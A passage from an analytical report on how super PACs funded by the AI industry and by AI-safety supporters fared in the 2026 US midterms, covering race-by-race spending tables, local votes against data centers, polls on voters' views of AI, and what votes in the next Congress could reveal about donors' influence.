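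| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
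| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of four races, and Public First in two of four. In these races, 96 percent of Leading the Future's money and about two-thirds of Public First's backed losers. Public First's success in Nebraska is weak evidence of its influence, because Fairshake spent $13.5 million on the same side.

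A candidate's party predicted these results much better than the source of the AI money did. The Republican lost in eight of the nine races, whichever network had helped. Democrats took control of Congress that night, and CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that economic issues had hurt Republicans. The networks' wins and losses in the table probably reflect mostly which party each one supported in each race.

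Several winners do want strict AI rules. Manny Rutinel, who beat Evans in Colorado, sponsored the state's 2024 AI law. Abdul El-Sayed, who beat Rogers in Michigan with support from Guardrails Alliance, had called for a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. Their wins show that a candidate can campaign for strict AI rules and win a competitive race, at least in a good year for Democrats.

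### Data centers on the ballot

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 20,000 homes, and five others banned data centers outright.

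Some of the local referenda on data centers were only advisory, but the margins were large. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent of voters said the city council should not approve AI data centers. In four other Illinois votes, all at the township level, between 74 and 83 percent opposed them, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026).

The country opposes data centers less uniformly than the 40 wins suggest, because residents are most likely to get such a question on the ballot where opposition is already strong. But national polls find clear majorities against local construction, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports the same among people who voted in November. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out that Democrats who took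 hard lines on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held.

These measures are the clearest public victory over the AI industry so far, and they resemble the early campaigns for smoke-free restaurants. But residents cited concerns about electricity, water, noise and land, so the votes are weak evidence that people would organise for model testing or incident reports. Banning a data center also does not make any AI model safer, and the company can usually build somewhere else.

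### How much did AI matter to voters?

Polls taken around the election seem to contradict each other. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI was the least common reason for people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Another national poll found that more than half of midterm voters considered AI and data centers a major or crucial factor.

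Both results could be right. Cygnal's figure seems to measure what mattered most to each voter, while respondents to the other poll could call AI important without ranking it above anything else. Someone who voted mainly because of grocery prices could count toward the majority in that poll without being in Cygnal's 1 percent. Cygnal's result is the better guide to what decided the election, and it fits the October survey in which far more people named the economy as important to their vote than named AI.

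Voters gave AI low priority, but they were not indifferent to it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said the voters he heard from felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. That mood can help a candidate who attacks AI companies, but it does not commit anyone to a particular safety law.

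### Did the money fail?

Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", since most of the Republicans it backed also lost and few voters chose a candidate because of AI. Hashim's claim before the election was also too sweeping. It held that voters wanted regulation so strongly that "no amount of PAC money" could overcome it, but Leading the Future did not spend most of its money on close races and seldom ran advertisements about regulation.

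Leading the Future said in July that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", and it can point to Bores's defeat and the many candidates it backed who won safe seats. White reports in *Election results* that crypto and AI groups together got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. But a donor who backs favourites will have a good record even if the donations change nothing. The candidates may still feel grateful, or at least return the group's calls, even if its money didn't affect the vote.

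Few critics of regulation had reason to treat the results as a public mandate for or against it. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Gardner (2026) distinguishes AI's role in the election from its role in voters' decisions and from the effect of the results on policy. A sceptic can use that distinction to argue against the safety movement that voters didn't necessarily endorse any of the bills in Congress just because AI money and data centers got a lot of attention in the campaign. The Cygnal poll supports this argument, but it doesn't support the idea that voters want the government to leave AI companies alone.

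The results also can't rule out a modest effect from the advertising. Suppose Leading the Future's help raised a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. Its candidates would then win, on average, 2.2 of the four races in the table instead of 2. Nobody could detect that difference even in a normal year, and in 2026 the swing to the Democrats would have hidden it.

In South Carolina, the money may even have hurt Graham. The $4.8 million from AI groups gave his opponent, Andrews, more evidence for her claim that data centers owned him. But Graham had already praised data centers in public, and Republicans also lost in states where AI groups spent little, so the attack may have made no difference.

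Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure because it consists of things that don't happen. If a legislator dropped a safety bill after watching the attacks on Bores, the election results wouldn't show it. Some evidence suggests that deterrence was weak. Lasher, El-Sayed and Rutinel all publicly supported strict rules, and members of Congress kept introducing safety bills throughout the autumn. But this evidence covers only people who spoke up, and there is no record of who decided not to.

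White argues that Fairshake's influence depends largely on fear and that its losses have made it less frightening. The same probably applies to Leading the Future, which has a smaller fund and a worse record in close races. But politicians may prefer to avoid an $8 million attack even if they would probably survive it.

### What votes in the next Congress could reveal

The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will provide better evidence than the election did of whether fear of super PACs matters. If it does, members who expect a difficult primary or general election in 2028 should be less willing to sponsor safety bills than similar members who are retiring or hold safe seats. Bouton and colleagues found that pattern in senators' votes on guns. Comparing members of the same party would help separate the effect of money from party loyalty.

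Rewards are easier to look for but require the same caution. Members whom Leading the Future helped will probably vote for light regulation more often than others, because the group chose many of them for their views. Changes of position would be more informative. If Moran stopped supporting the kill-switch bill, or if several Democrats the group helped began to support preemption without federal safety rules, the group's money would be a plausible explanation. If they voted as they had before, the money probably bought little beyond goodwill.

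The most revealing decisions may be ones that voters can hardly trace, such as a narrower definition or a preemption clause in a long spending bill, rather than recorded votes on AI. Leading the Future's donors may get more for their money from changes like these than they got from the campaign against Bores. Hashim expects the group to return in 2028 with a more partisan plan.
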